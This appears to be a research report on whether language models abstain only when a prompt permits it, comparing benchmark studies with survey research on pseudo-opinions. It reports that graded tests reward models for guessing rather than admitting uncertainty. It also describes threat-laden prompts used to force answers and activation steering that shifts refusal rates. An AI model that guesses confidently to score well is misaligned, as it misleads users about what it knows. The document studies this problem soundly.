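# Whether language models abstain only when explicitly given permission to

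## What abstention and permission mean for a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. When asked a factual question, it can answer or abstain, which means replying that it does not know or that the question has no answer. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, then asks again and adds, "Say you don't know if you are unsure." The added sentence permits the model to abstain but gives it no information about the birthday. If the model gives a date the first time and abstains the second time, that sentence has changed its reply.

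Giving a model permission to abstain can greatly increase how often it does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put the same 500 trivia questions to twelve versions of small open models. On average, the models abstained on 4% of the questions when given only the question, and on 55% when the prompt added "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'". Similarly, survey researchers have found that people offer opinions on nonexistent laws far less often when the question includes a no-opinion option.

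The question is whether language models abstain only when the prompt explicitly permits it. There are three possible explanations. Permission may let a model act on a judgement it already makes about whether it can answer. It may cause abstention by itself, whether or not the model could have answered. Or training may set the default, so that some models abstain without permission while others answer even when they have it. Distinguishing these explanations requires defining abstention and permission carefully, and deciding how to measure the effect of permission on abstention.

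### Kinds of abstention

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for any refusal to answer and trace it to the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Matched examples from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrate these grounds. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" is easy to answer, but not if the title is replaced with an invented one, *Starlight Reverie*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is clear, and the model may be able to write it, but its developers may want it to refuse.

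In this report, abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know the answer or the question has none. It excludes refusals on safety grounds. A model that will not explain lock-picking is refusing because the explanation might cause harm, and permission to say "I don't know" does not address that reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, also excludes refusals over policy, safety and copyright.

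Lacking an answer and facing a question without one call for different tests. A trivia question has an answer that somebody knows, so whether a model should abstain on it depends on the model. A question without an answer calls for abstention from every model. Kirichenko and colleagues count six situations of this broad type:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- events may have overtaken the training data;
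- the answer depends on one's point of view;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

In one of their examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but does not mention the dog's weight. Some questions fit more than one category. Itai and colleagues classify the question about *Starlight Reverie* under limits of knowledge, but it could equally be classified as a false premise, since it assumes that the book exists.

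There is some evidence that the grounds for abstaining also overlap inside the model. Itai and colleagues recorded the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions that call for abstention and on similar answerable questions, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the middle layers' activations while the model ran made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. The difference computed for one ground also changed how often the model abstained on the others, including safety refusals. An intervention meant to change how often a model answers "I don't know" may therefore also change how often it refuses requests, at least in models of this size.

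Researchers also have to decide which replies count as abstentions. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, where a model says it does not know and then guesses. In *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), which tests models on short physics videos, graders treat a hedge followed by a commitment as an answer, and treat "neither" as an abstention when the question offers two choices. Kirichenko and colleagues accept caveats and partial answers as abstention. These choices can change the measured abstention rate considerably. When Moon gave models a scoring rule, 12.7% of the replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and a further 7.7% abstained without declaring it there, so a keyword check on opening sentences would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.

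### Degrees of permission

Permission is anything in the prompt that presents abstaining as an acceptable reply. Its forms differ in how much they spell out.

At the bottom of the scale, the prompt does not mention abstaining, so any abstention is unasked, as in the 4% that Moon found.

The next form of permission is an extra answer option. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Nishanth Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2024) included the choice "I Don't Know/ None of the above" in multiple-choice questions. This label covers both not knowing the answer and a fault in the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" to questions with two possible answers. By itself, an extra option lets a model abstain but gives no guidance on when to do so.

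Open questions have no list of options, so a sentence in the prompt has to give permission to abstain. Moon used "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and abstention rose from 4% to 54%. That sentence also restricts the form of the reply, which might explain part of the rise, although in a separate comparison a request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention. A weaker hint may have no effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". The model gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in autumn, when the birthday falls. "If you know" implied that the model could reply differently if it didn't know, but a date was the only reply the prompt described.

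An instruction to abstain when unsure goes further, because it sets a condition for abstaining. Moon's 55% result came from an instruction of this type. Pramono and colleagues also used one, adding a single sentence to an otherwise unchanged prompt that asked for "I don't know" instead of a guess when the evidence was insufficient.

A prompt can also describe when to abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions and let models choose one of the remaining options or abstain. Every prompt stated a penalty for a wrong choice. The table shows how often models still picked a wrong option on questions they had solved in every run when the correct option was present.

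| Model | Scoring rule only | Plus "if you are unsure" | Plus a warning that no option may be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

The description worked best in all six models that Kim and Jung compared this way, while advice about being unsure sometimes gave slightly worse results. A plausible reason is that a model able to solve the problem is not unsure about the mathematics, and only the description mentions the fault in the list of options.

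The most exact form of permission is a stated scoring rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the rule into the prompt with a threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering scores *p* on average, so it beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. A version with penalties sets the same threshold by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering matches abstaining on average when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 0, or *p* = 75%.

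More explicit permission does not reliably produce more abstention. In Moon's experiment, the rule with a 75% threshold led to 20% abstention, the bare line about "I abstain" led to 54%, and the two together led to 91%. Wording also matters when the degree of permission stays the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given percentage. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases, 13 of which brought Gemma above 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

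Some prompts both permit abstention and add pressure to avoid mistakes. The strongest clause in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* is a warning that mistakes will send the prompt's writer to prison. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) compared a neutral clause with an extreme one on questions about images, roughly half of them unanswerable. With the extreme clause, Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate rose from 0.5% to 21.6%, and GPT-5's from 3.0% to 23.0%. Such results mix the effect of permission with the effect of a threat.

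Prompts can also forbid abstaining. Moon's version reads "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure", and adds that an abstention counts as incorrect. A required format can have much the same effect without any prohibition. A model told to answer only with a number from 1 to 4 can't say "I don't know" without breaking the format, unless one of the numbers stands for it.

### Measuring the effect of permission

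Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers; the rest is its abstention rate. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Neither shows what the model held back. For that, researchers use a forced second pass: after each abstention they ask for a best guess and grade it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, supply the two-stage measure that follows from this, selectivity, or *J*:

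*J* = (share of would-be wrong answers withheld) − (share of would-be right answers withheld)

A value of 1 means the model withheld every wrong answer and no right one. At 0, abstention is unrelated to correctness, and below 0 the model is more likely to withhold right answers than wrong ones. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0.

A model might get 50 of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all, and abstain on 40 when given permission. The forced second pass could then show that 35 of the 40 withheld answers would have been wrong (case A), or only 20 (case B).

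| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers withheld | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Selectivity (*J*) | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The abstention rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show what permission did. In case A, the user loses 5 right answers and avoids 35 wrong ones. In case B, the model does no better than if it had picked the 40 questions at random, and 20 of its abstentions are over-abstention, meaning it would have answered those questions correctly.

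Accuracy on answered questions can mislead too. If the same model answered only one question and got it right, its accuracy would be 100%, but its *J* would be only 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02. *J* is also limited, because it depends partly on how often the model abstains. With 40 abstentions and 50 would-be errors, *J* can't exceed 0.80, even if every abstention falls on a would-be error.

When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, they found 66% accuracy, which is 16 points above chance for questions with two possible answers. A model may also answer the same question differently under different prompts, in which case the forced guess is only an estimate of the answer it withheld when it abstained. When a question has no answer, asking again cannot recover one, so researchers compute *J*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains minus the share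 of answerable questions on which it abstains.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's abstention performance with permission and without it. In *TRAPSBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% of unanswerable items under the plain prompt and on 83% after Pramono and colleagues added their sentence permitting abstention. Its abstentions on answerable items rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%, so most of the extra abstentions were correct. *J* therefore rose from about 0.29 to 0.79, a gap of 0.50.

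### Calibration and selective abstention

A model can state how confident it is without abstaining. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To abstain selectively, a model has to treat the questions it would get wrong differently from those it would get right. A model that is right half the time and attaches 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives it no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that states 99% confidence for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one is poorly calibrated, but withholding every answer below 97% would remove all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

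*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025) found that the stated confidence of twelve models of the 2024 generation averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Correcting the overall level of confidence would improve calibration, but with a gap of under two points, a confidence cut-off would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

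## How survey respondents invent opinions, and what a no-opinion option changes

Survey researchers were already measuring how permission to give no opinion affects people's answers in the 1970s. They used split-ballot experiments, which randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different wording of the same question. Because the split is random, a difference between the halves that is too large for chance must come from the wording. To test a no-opinion option, researchers offer it to only one half. The difference in how many people decline to answer corresponds to the difference between a model's abstention rates with and without permission.

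### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati told people that some wanted to repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law they had invented, and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) reports that 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample took a side. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* reports that the share fell to 10% when a filter question first let people say they had no opinion.

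Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same in national samples, using two real pieces of legislation that almost nobody could have heard of. Without a filter, 31% of respondents gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act in 1978, and 26% gave one on the Monetary Control Bill in 1979. Adding a filter reduced both figures to 10% or less. An invented law is a cleaner test than an obscure one because the researcher doesn't have to assume that respondents know nothing about it.

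A no-opinion option also changes the answers to ordinary questions. When the 1978 General Social Survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said "don't know" if the question did not mention that reply, compared with 22.4% when it was offered. Smith puts the typical increase in Schuman and Presser's experiments at 20 to 25 percentage points.

Later polls repeated the question about the Public Affairs Act. HuffPost's *Beware* describes a 2013 online poll in which the polling company YouGov asked 334 Americans and offered "unsure" as an answer. The great majority chose it, but 15% still agreed or disagreed with repealing the law. In another YouGov poll, in Britain, 18% gave an opinion (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). A no-opinion option therefore removes most pseudo-opinions, but some people still answer when they can easily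 decline.

### What a pseudo-opinion expresses

In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) attributed these answers largely to pressure from the way interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" replies. They based this on a split-ballot experiment and a replication, using three fictitious issues. An interviewer who asks again after hearing "don't know" suggests to the respondent that it was the wrong kind of reply. In one of the group's experiments, adding the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of respondents giving an opinion on the Public Affairs Act from 24% to 4%, HuffPost reports. That wording may have worked so well because it lets people decline without admitting ignorance.

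Pressure can explain why people answer, but not which side they take. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in the 1960s that people without an opinion choose as if flipping a coin. He was trying to explain why the same people, interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, gave answers that correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, although overall public opinion had hardly changed.

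Answers about unknown laws do not appear to be random. Smith identifies three ways respondents arrive at them. A few confuse the law with a real one they have heard of. Some have no idea what the question means and pick an answer blindly to avoid saying so. Many others infer a meaning from the name. For example, a person who supports curbing inflation might support a Monetary Control Act because they assume it would curb inflation. The reasoning is sound, but the assumption is false because the act dealt with bank regulation.

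Respondents also seem to draw on party loyalty rather than answer at random. In 2013, YouGov told a separate group that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When the question named the Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

British interviews from August 2006 produced similar results. The polling company Ipsos MORI asked half of a sample about a fictitious Monetary Control Bill and the other half about a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill, using a five-point scale with a neutral middle but no "don't know" option. Only 15% took a side on the first bill and 11% on the second. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle, which probably gave people a way to avoid answering. Labour voters were more likely than others to support the agricultural bill, perhaps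 because they thought it was about aid to poor countries, a prominent issue at the time.

In the same interviews, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give a pseudo-opinion. For the agricultural bill, this effect was stronger when the question about interest came before the question about the bill. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give a pseudo-opinion, though this was statistically clear only for the agricultural bill. People seem to invent opinions partly to live up to their image of themselves as informed.

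Researchers disagree about how much this discredits opinion polls. *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?*, a review of a later book by Bishop, argues that well-designed questions on obscure subjects still reveal coherent preferences that reflect people's interests and values. The Monetary Control example partly supports this, since the answers express a view on inflation, but they are still unfounded as answers about the act itself.

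### Whether the option removes false answers or suppresses true ones

Asking about a fictitious law can show how many unfounded answers a no-opinion option removes, but not how many genuine ones it suppresses, because nobody has a genuine opinion about such a law. Selectivity (*J*) depends on both. The filter cut opinions on the Public Affairs Act from 33% to 10%, a drop of about 70%. If it also silenced 70% of the people with real opinions on real laws, its *J* would be 0.

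Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that no-opinion options suppress real opinions. Forming an opinion on a policy takes mental work, and people who want to get through a questionnaire may settle for the first acceptable answer, which is known as satisficing. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer that takes almost no work. In nine experiments, the researchers found that no-opinion options attracted people who had opinions but were making little effort, and that offering these options did not improve the quality of the data.

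The argument changed how people run surveys. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, call it conventional wisdom and note that many survey organisations now leave out the no-opinion option. For example, when people fill in the General Social Survey themselves, they can skip an attitude question, but the listed answers do not include "don't know".

A 1956 election survey provides more evidence that "don't know" can conceal an attitude. People who took no side could say either that they had no opinion or that they were "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that about 60% of these replies expressed no opinion and 34% expressed mixed feelings. Someone with mixed feelings has thought about the issue, so recording their answer as "no opinion" loses information.

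People with more education, more knowledge of the topic and more interest in it are less likely to give a no-opinion reply, according to *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002). This pattern does not settle the dispute, because it could arise either from uninformed people using the option to admit that they have no view or from people who find the question hard using it as an excuse to stop thinking.

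Elkjær and Wlezien therefore looked for effects that the two accounts predict differently. In a preregistered online experiment in late 2022, they asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, and half the sample also had a "don't know" option. People with that option declined to answer 15% of the time, while those who could only skip did so on 10 of 19,240 questions. Among people offered "don't know", 38.5% chose it on the estate tax, a tax on inheritances, but only about 6% did on the minimum wage.

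If a no-opinion option removes shaky answers, the people who still answer should be more certain of their opinions. They were more certain by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Satisficing gives no particular reason to expect this, although people can be unsure of an opinion they do hold.

The balance of opinion offers a second test. If people who would choose "don't know" have ordinary opinions and are merely saving effort, leaving the option out should not change the balance between support and opposition. If they have no opinion and guess, it should pull the balance towards 50–50. Suppose that a share *d* would choose "don't know", that a fraction *g* of them would otherwise guess, and that support among everyone else is *m*. Then

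support without the option = *m* − *d* × *g* × (*m* − 0.5)

If *m* is 70%, *d* is 20% and half of the "don't know" group guesses, support falls only from 70% to 68%. Because that much guessing changes support so little, a stable balance of opinion is weak evidence that nobody guesses.

Across the eight issues, Elkjær and Wlezien found a shift of one percentage point in the direction expected from guessing. They estimate that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" guessed when that option was missing, and that the rest had a preference. The estimate varies greatly with political knowledge, which they measured with five factual questions. The last two columns below come from multiplying the published figures.

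| Political knowledge | Would say "don't know" | Of these, would otherwise guess | Guesses removed, as a share of all answers | Real preferences lost, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 or 1 correct) | 22.5% | 73% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| High (4 or 5 correct) | 10.7% | 4% | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| Everyone | 15% | 37% | 5.6% | 9.4% |

On these figures, a no-opinion option removes guesses among people who know little about politics, as its defenders want, but it also removes real preferences among people who know a lot, as Krosnick and colleagues feared. Overall, it removes more real preferences than guesses.

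The estimates are rough. The one-point shift was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), so the corresponding 37% estimate is uncertain. The method also assumes that people without an opinion split evenly, but the research on fictitious laws found that many of them answer from party loyalty or the name of the bill. Such answers can push the total in either direction, and the method may count them as real preferences. On three of the eight issues, uninformed respondents did not move towards an even split when they lost the no-opinion option.

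Guessing was clearest on the estate tax. Uninformed respondents who weren't offered a no-opinion option split almost equally between keeping the tax and abolishing it. Among those who were offered the option and still gave an opinion, only 39% wanted to keep the tax.

The two sides of this dispute match two of the explanations for why models abstain when they have permission. If the option mostly lets people admit they have no opinion, permission lets them report a judgement they have already made. If it mostly gives them an easy way to avoid answering, the permission itself causes them to abstain. The 2022 experiment suggests that both effects can occur with the same question, in proportions that depend on what the respondent knows.

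### Survey questions put to language models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether wording changes known to affect people affect models in the same way. They altered questions from a Pew Research survey panel in five such ways and drew 50 answers per question from each of nine models. The models were versions of Llama 2, a variant called Solar, and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old.

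One of the alterations added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle answer. For example, a question about how many neighbours share the respondent's political views might offer five answers from "all of them" to "none of them", with "about half" in the middle. Some people with no idea choose "about half", and some of them choose "don't know" instead when it is available. Tjuatja and colleagues therefore measured how much the share choosing the middle answer fell.

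No model followed the human pattern across all five alterations. The models also reacted to changes that do not affect people, such as misspelled words. Chat models, trained on people's ratings of their replies, tended to react less than their base models to the alterations that sway people, but they reacted more to spelling errors. Where misspellings had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was 81% larger on average in the chat version.

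The spelling errors are a useful control for any experiment on permission. Adding a sentence or an option also makes the prompt longer and changes its format. If a model's answers shift when a few letters change places, some of the shift after adding "I don't know" may come from these other changes to the prompt. A researcher can check by adding an irrelevant sentence or option of the same length.

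The experiment is weak evidence about whether models invent opinions, though. The questions were about real subjects, and moving away from a middle answer is not the same as withdrawing an invented one. The procedure also gave models no way to abstain unless they were offered the option. Tjuatja and colleagues instructed each model to reply with the letter of an answer and repeated the prompt until it did. They had to drop GPT-4 because it rarely gave a valid answer.

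In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examine what happens without that pressure. In January 2024 they gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. The prompt listed the answers but did not require the model to pick one.

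Many models didn't choose an answer. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Zephyr never made a valid choice, and the other version of GPT-3.5 made only one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an answer for about 76% of the statements. The online respondents in the 2022 experiment almost never skipped a question, even though they could. These models, by contrast, often declined to choose even though the prompt didn't offer that option.

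Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful demands. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under these demands, both versions of GPT-3.5 chose an answer at least 80% of the time, but GPT-4 still almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped once the prompt included the warning about losing a job.

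The forced answers were unstable. When Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question, asking for the model's "view" in one version and its "thoughts" in another, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. They had set the models to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the contradictions came from the wording, not chance. Changes in wording can sway people with no settled opinion just as easily.

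Most of the replies without a valid choice fall outside this report's definition of abstention, because the model said it had no opinions, not that it didn't know the answer. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of these replies and found that 95% stressed the model's inability to hold opinions, typically because it was an AI. In 63% the model gave arguments on both sides, and only 6% were outright refusals. A model that can argue both sides of a tax policy knows enough about it to answer. Developers had probably trained these models to stay out of political disputes.

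The result shows that a model's default can depend heavily on the kind of question. Moon's small open models abstained on only 4% of trivia questions without permission to do so, while several of the models Röttger and colleagues tested declined nearly every political statement. The two studies tested different models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a general tendency to answer whatever the prompt contains would not explain both results.

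It also shows that a study's method can hide abstention. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test used prompts meant to make them choose. Readers of those studies would have learned which side a model took, but not that it took neither when the prompt did not push it to choose.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

When someone chooses "don't know" on the estate tax, researchers cannot check what that person really thinks, so Elkjær and Wlezien had to infer the amount of guessing from a small shift in the total. A trivia question has a correct answer, so asking it again and requiring an answer shows directly how many right and wrong answers were removed by permission to abstain. For factual questions, measurement can largely settle the dispute that has divided survey researchers for decades.

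Questions without an answer are closer to the survey case. Asking a model about the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* is like asking a survey respondent about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, because every substantive reply is unfounded and nobody loses a correct one by abstaining. Like an experiment with a fictitious law, a benchmark made up only of such questions can't show how many correct answers are lost through abstaining. A model that always abstains scores well on it, so the benchmark also needs answerable questions.

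Models are also easier to question twice. People remember what they have just said, which is one reason researchers give different wordings to different halves of a sample. When Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of their questions to the same people with the "don't know" option switched, one respondent complained, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer". A model has no memory of the first conversation when it starts a new one, so researchers can ask it every question with and without permission to abstain and see exactly which replies change. A split ballot shows only how many people the wording affected.

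The motives that explain human answers do not easily explain a model's answers either. A model has no embarrassment to avoid in front of an interviewer, and nothing suggests that it answers to appear interested in politics. Satisficing also fits poorly, at least for short replies, because a model that answers with a single letter does the same amount of computation whichever letter it produces, so choosing "don't know" saves none. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers could shorten the process by abstaining early, but whether it abstains for that reason would depend on what its training rewarded.

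Unlike survey respondents, models are trained and tested on graded answers. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. In this respect, a model is more like a student taking an exam with no penalty for errors than a person answering a pollster. The student fills in every blank, even when they know which answers are guesses.

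## The view that permission releases a judgement the model already makes

On this view, a language model can often tell a question it can answer from one it can't, but it answers both because answering is its default. Permission to abstain changes its reply but not its judgement. Similarly, a survey respondent may give a pseudo-opinion only because the question offers no other reply.

If this view is right, permission to abstain should raise abstention far more on questions without an answer than on questions the model can answer. Some trace of the difference between the two kinds of question should also exist inside the model when the prompt does not mention abstaining, even when the model invents an answer.

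### GPT-3 and "yo be real"

The argument began in July 2020 with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) asked it ordinary and absurd questions, and it answered both in the same tone. When asked "How do you sporgle a morgle?", it replied that you use a sporgle. It also said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense or say "I don't know".

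GPT-3 was not trained as an assistant and continued whatever text it received, so Lacker started each session with a prompt, suggested by OpenAI, of five factual questions and their answers. The prompt did not show how to reply to a nonsense question, and in effect it described an AI that answers everything. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction describing a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to nonsense questions. Cammarata said this was because GPT-3 does not try to be right, and "it's trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do".

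*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) describes a larger test, with 13 example questions in the prompt, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to 14 of 15 new nonsense questions, missing only one about how to calculate the volume of a square. It dismissed only 2 of 26 sensible questions that could be answered. Of another ten that nobody could answer, such as what the questioner had in their pocket, it dismissed five and answered the rest, predicting, for example, that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055.

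These figures give a selectivity (*J*) of about 0.86, but they overstate how selective GPT-3 was. It had first dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense. It answered correctly once the prompt included two sensible "how" questions. It also dismissed three of four sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. One example asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" to "Where do people learn to play piano?" Some of its replies therefore depended on whether the question resembled the examples, not on whether it made sense.

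As well as giving permission, a prompt like Cammarata's indicates that some questions may be nonsense, which is rare in ordinary text. Suppose GPT-3 would otherwise give each question a 1 in 10,000 probability of being nonsense. Raising that probability to 80% for a particular question would take evidence favouring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1. If the prompt raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence of 8 to 1 is enough, and a single unfamiliar word might supply that. In that case permission would lower the amount of evidence needed to reach a judgement, rather than release a judgement the model had already made.

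### Matched videos with and without an answer

A better test uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether they can be answered. Pramono and colleagues built 1,404 such pairs for TRAPSBench with a physics simulator. In 202 pairs, one video shows the outcome of an event and the other hides it behind an opaque wall. In another 500, the second video stops before the end of an unpredictable process, such as dice tumbling down steps. The remaining 702 pairs keep the answerable video and change the question to one that has no answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

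Sixteen models from five families took the test. The plain prompt describes the model as a reasoning module in a robot and asks for a brief analysis and a final answer. The other prompt adds the sentence asking for "I don't know" instead of a guess. Three models, one of which was also among the sixteen, judged by majority vote whether each reply was an abstention. The table shows the results for six of the sixteen, first without permission and then with it.

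| Model | Abstention on unanswerable items | Abstention on answerable items | Selectivity (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 0.09 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.03 → 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.29 → 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.27 → 0.30 |
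| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.40 → 0.50 |

The results for the GPT-5 and Gemini models are close to what the view predicts. One sentence giving permission made GPT-5 High abstain on almost six times as many unanswerable items, and the model still answered nearly all the answerable ones. With permission, eleven of the sixteen models abstained on less than 5% of answerable items. No model's accuracy on answerable items changed by more than about two points. Pramono and colleagues also calculate an overall score for each model by multiplying its accuracy by *J*. The best score was 0.29 with the plain prompt and 0.57 with permission.

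The extra text in the prompt does not explain the change. A third version of the prompt asked for a structured reply with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, but did not mention abstaining. With this version, GPT-5 High's abstention rate stayed at 10%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 30% to 28%.

However, some of the gap may come from pressure in the plain prompt, which asks for a final answer and tells the model that its output directly informs a robot's decisions in real time, with accuracy and efficiency both critical. A user who typed only the question might see the model abstain more often without being told it may.

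Models do not answer everything by default, either. Without permission, Qwen3-VL Instruct abstained on 82% of the faulty questions about unpredictable scenes, but on only about 12% of the videos that stopped too early. The typical model detected a fault in the question about four times as often as a gap in the video. Evidently, a model can abstain without permission when the fault is obvious enough.

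Permission also had much less effect on some scenes than on others. It raised average abstention from 41% to 81% when the question was which of two balls would leave a tunnel first, but only from 0% to 4% when the question was whether a block would slide off a surface. Pramono and colleagues suggest that models have strong expectations about blocks and treat a yes-or-no question as one that must have an answer. A defender of the view can say that the models had no judgement to release in the block scenes, but that reply could be used to explain any failure unless there is a way to detect the judgement without relying on abstentions.

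### When abstention rises on answerable questions too

A rise in abstention is evidence of a hidden judgement only if the model keeps answering the questions that have answers. The abstention rate of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open Google model, rose by 33 percentage points on unanswerable items, more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but it also rose from 2.8% to 25.6% on answerable items. Most of the increase was therefore a general increase in abstention, and *J* rose by only about 0.10. A benchmark with no answerable items would have ranked Gemma's improvement above Gemini's.

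Most of the answers Gemma withheld on answerable items would probably have been wrong, because its accuracy on those items fell only from 47% to 46%, although it now abstained on a quarter of them. The true loss may be larger, since the graders could credit a reply that mentioned the right answer in its reasoning and then abstained. Gemma is often wrong about these videos even when they show the outcome, so its abstentions may partly reflect a judgement that it can't make out what happened, which is different from judging that the video doesn't contain the answer.

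### Signals inside the model

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes express doubt there and then leave it out of the answer. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 failures from each of six models, where a failure meant answering an unanswerable item. In the three models with visible reasoning, 17% to 24% of the failures included doubt that was missing from the final answer. These cases fit the view well, but they are a minority. In 87% to 99% of the failures, the model described something that the video did not show. In one example, the moving object was completely hidden, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described it entering from the right, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. The text of such a reply shows little sign of a suppressed judgement.

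Pramono and colleagues therefore examined the hidden states of three open models, starting with Qwen3-VL-8B. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces as the model processes a prompt. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the item has an answer.

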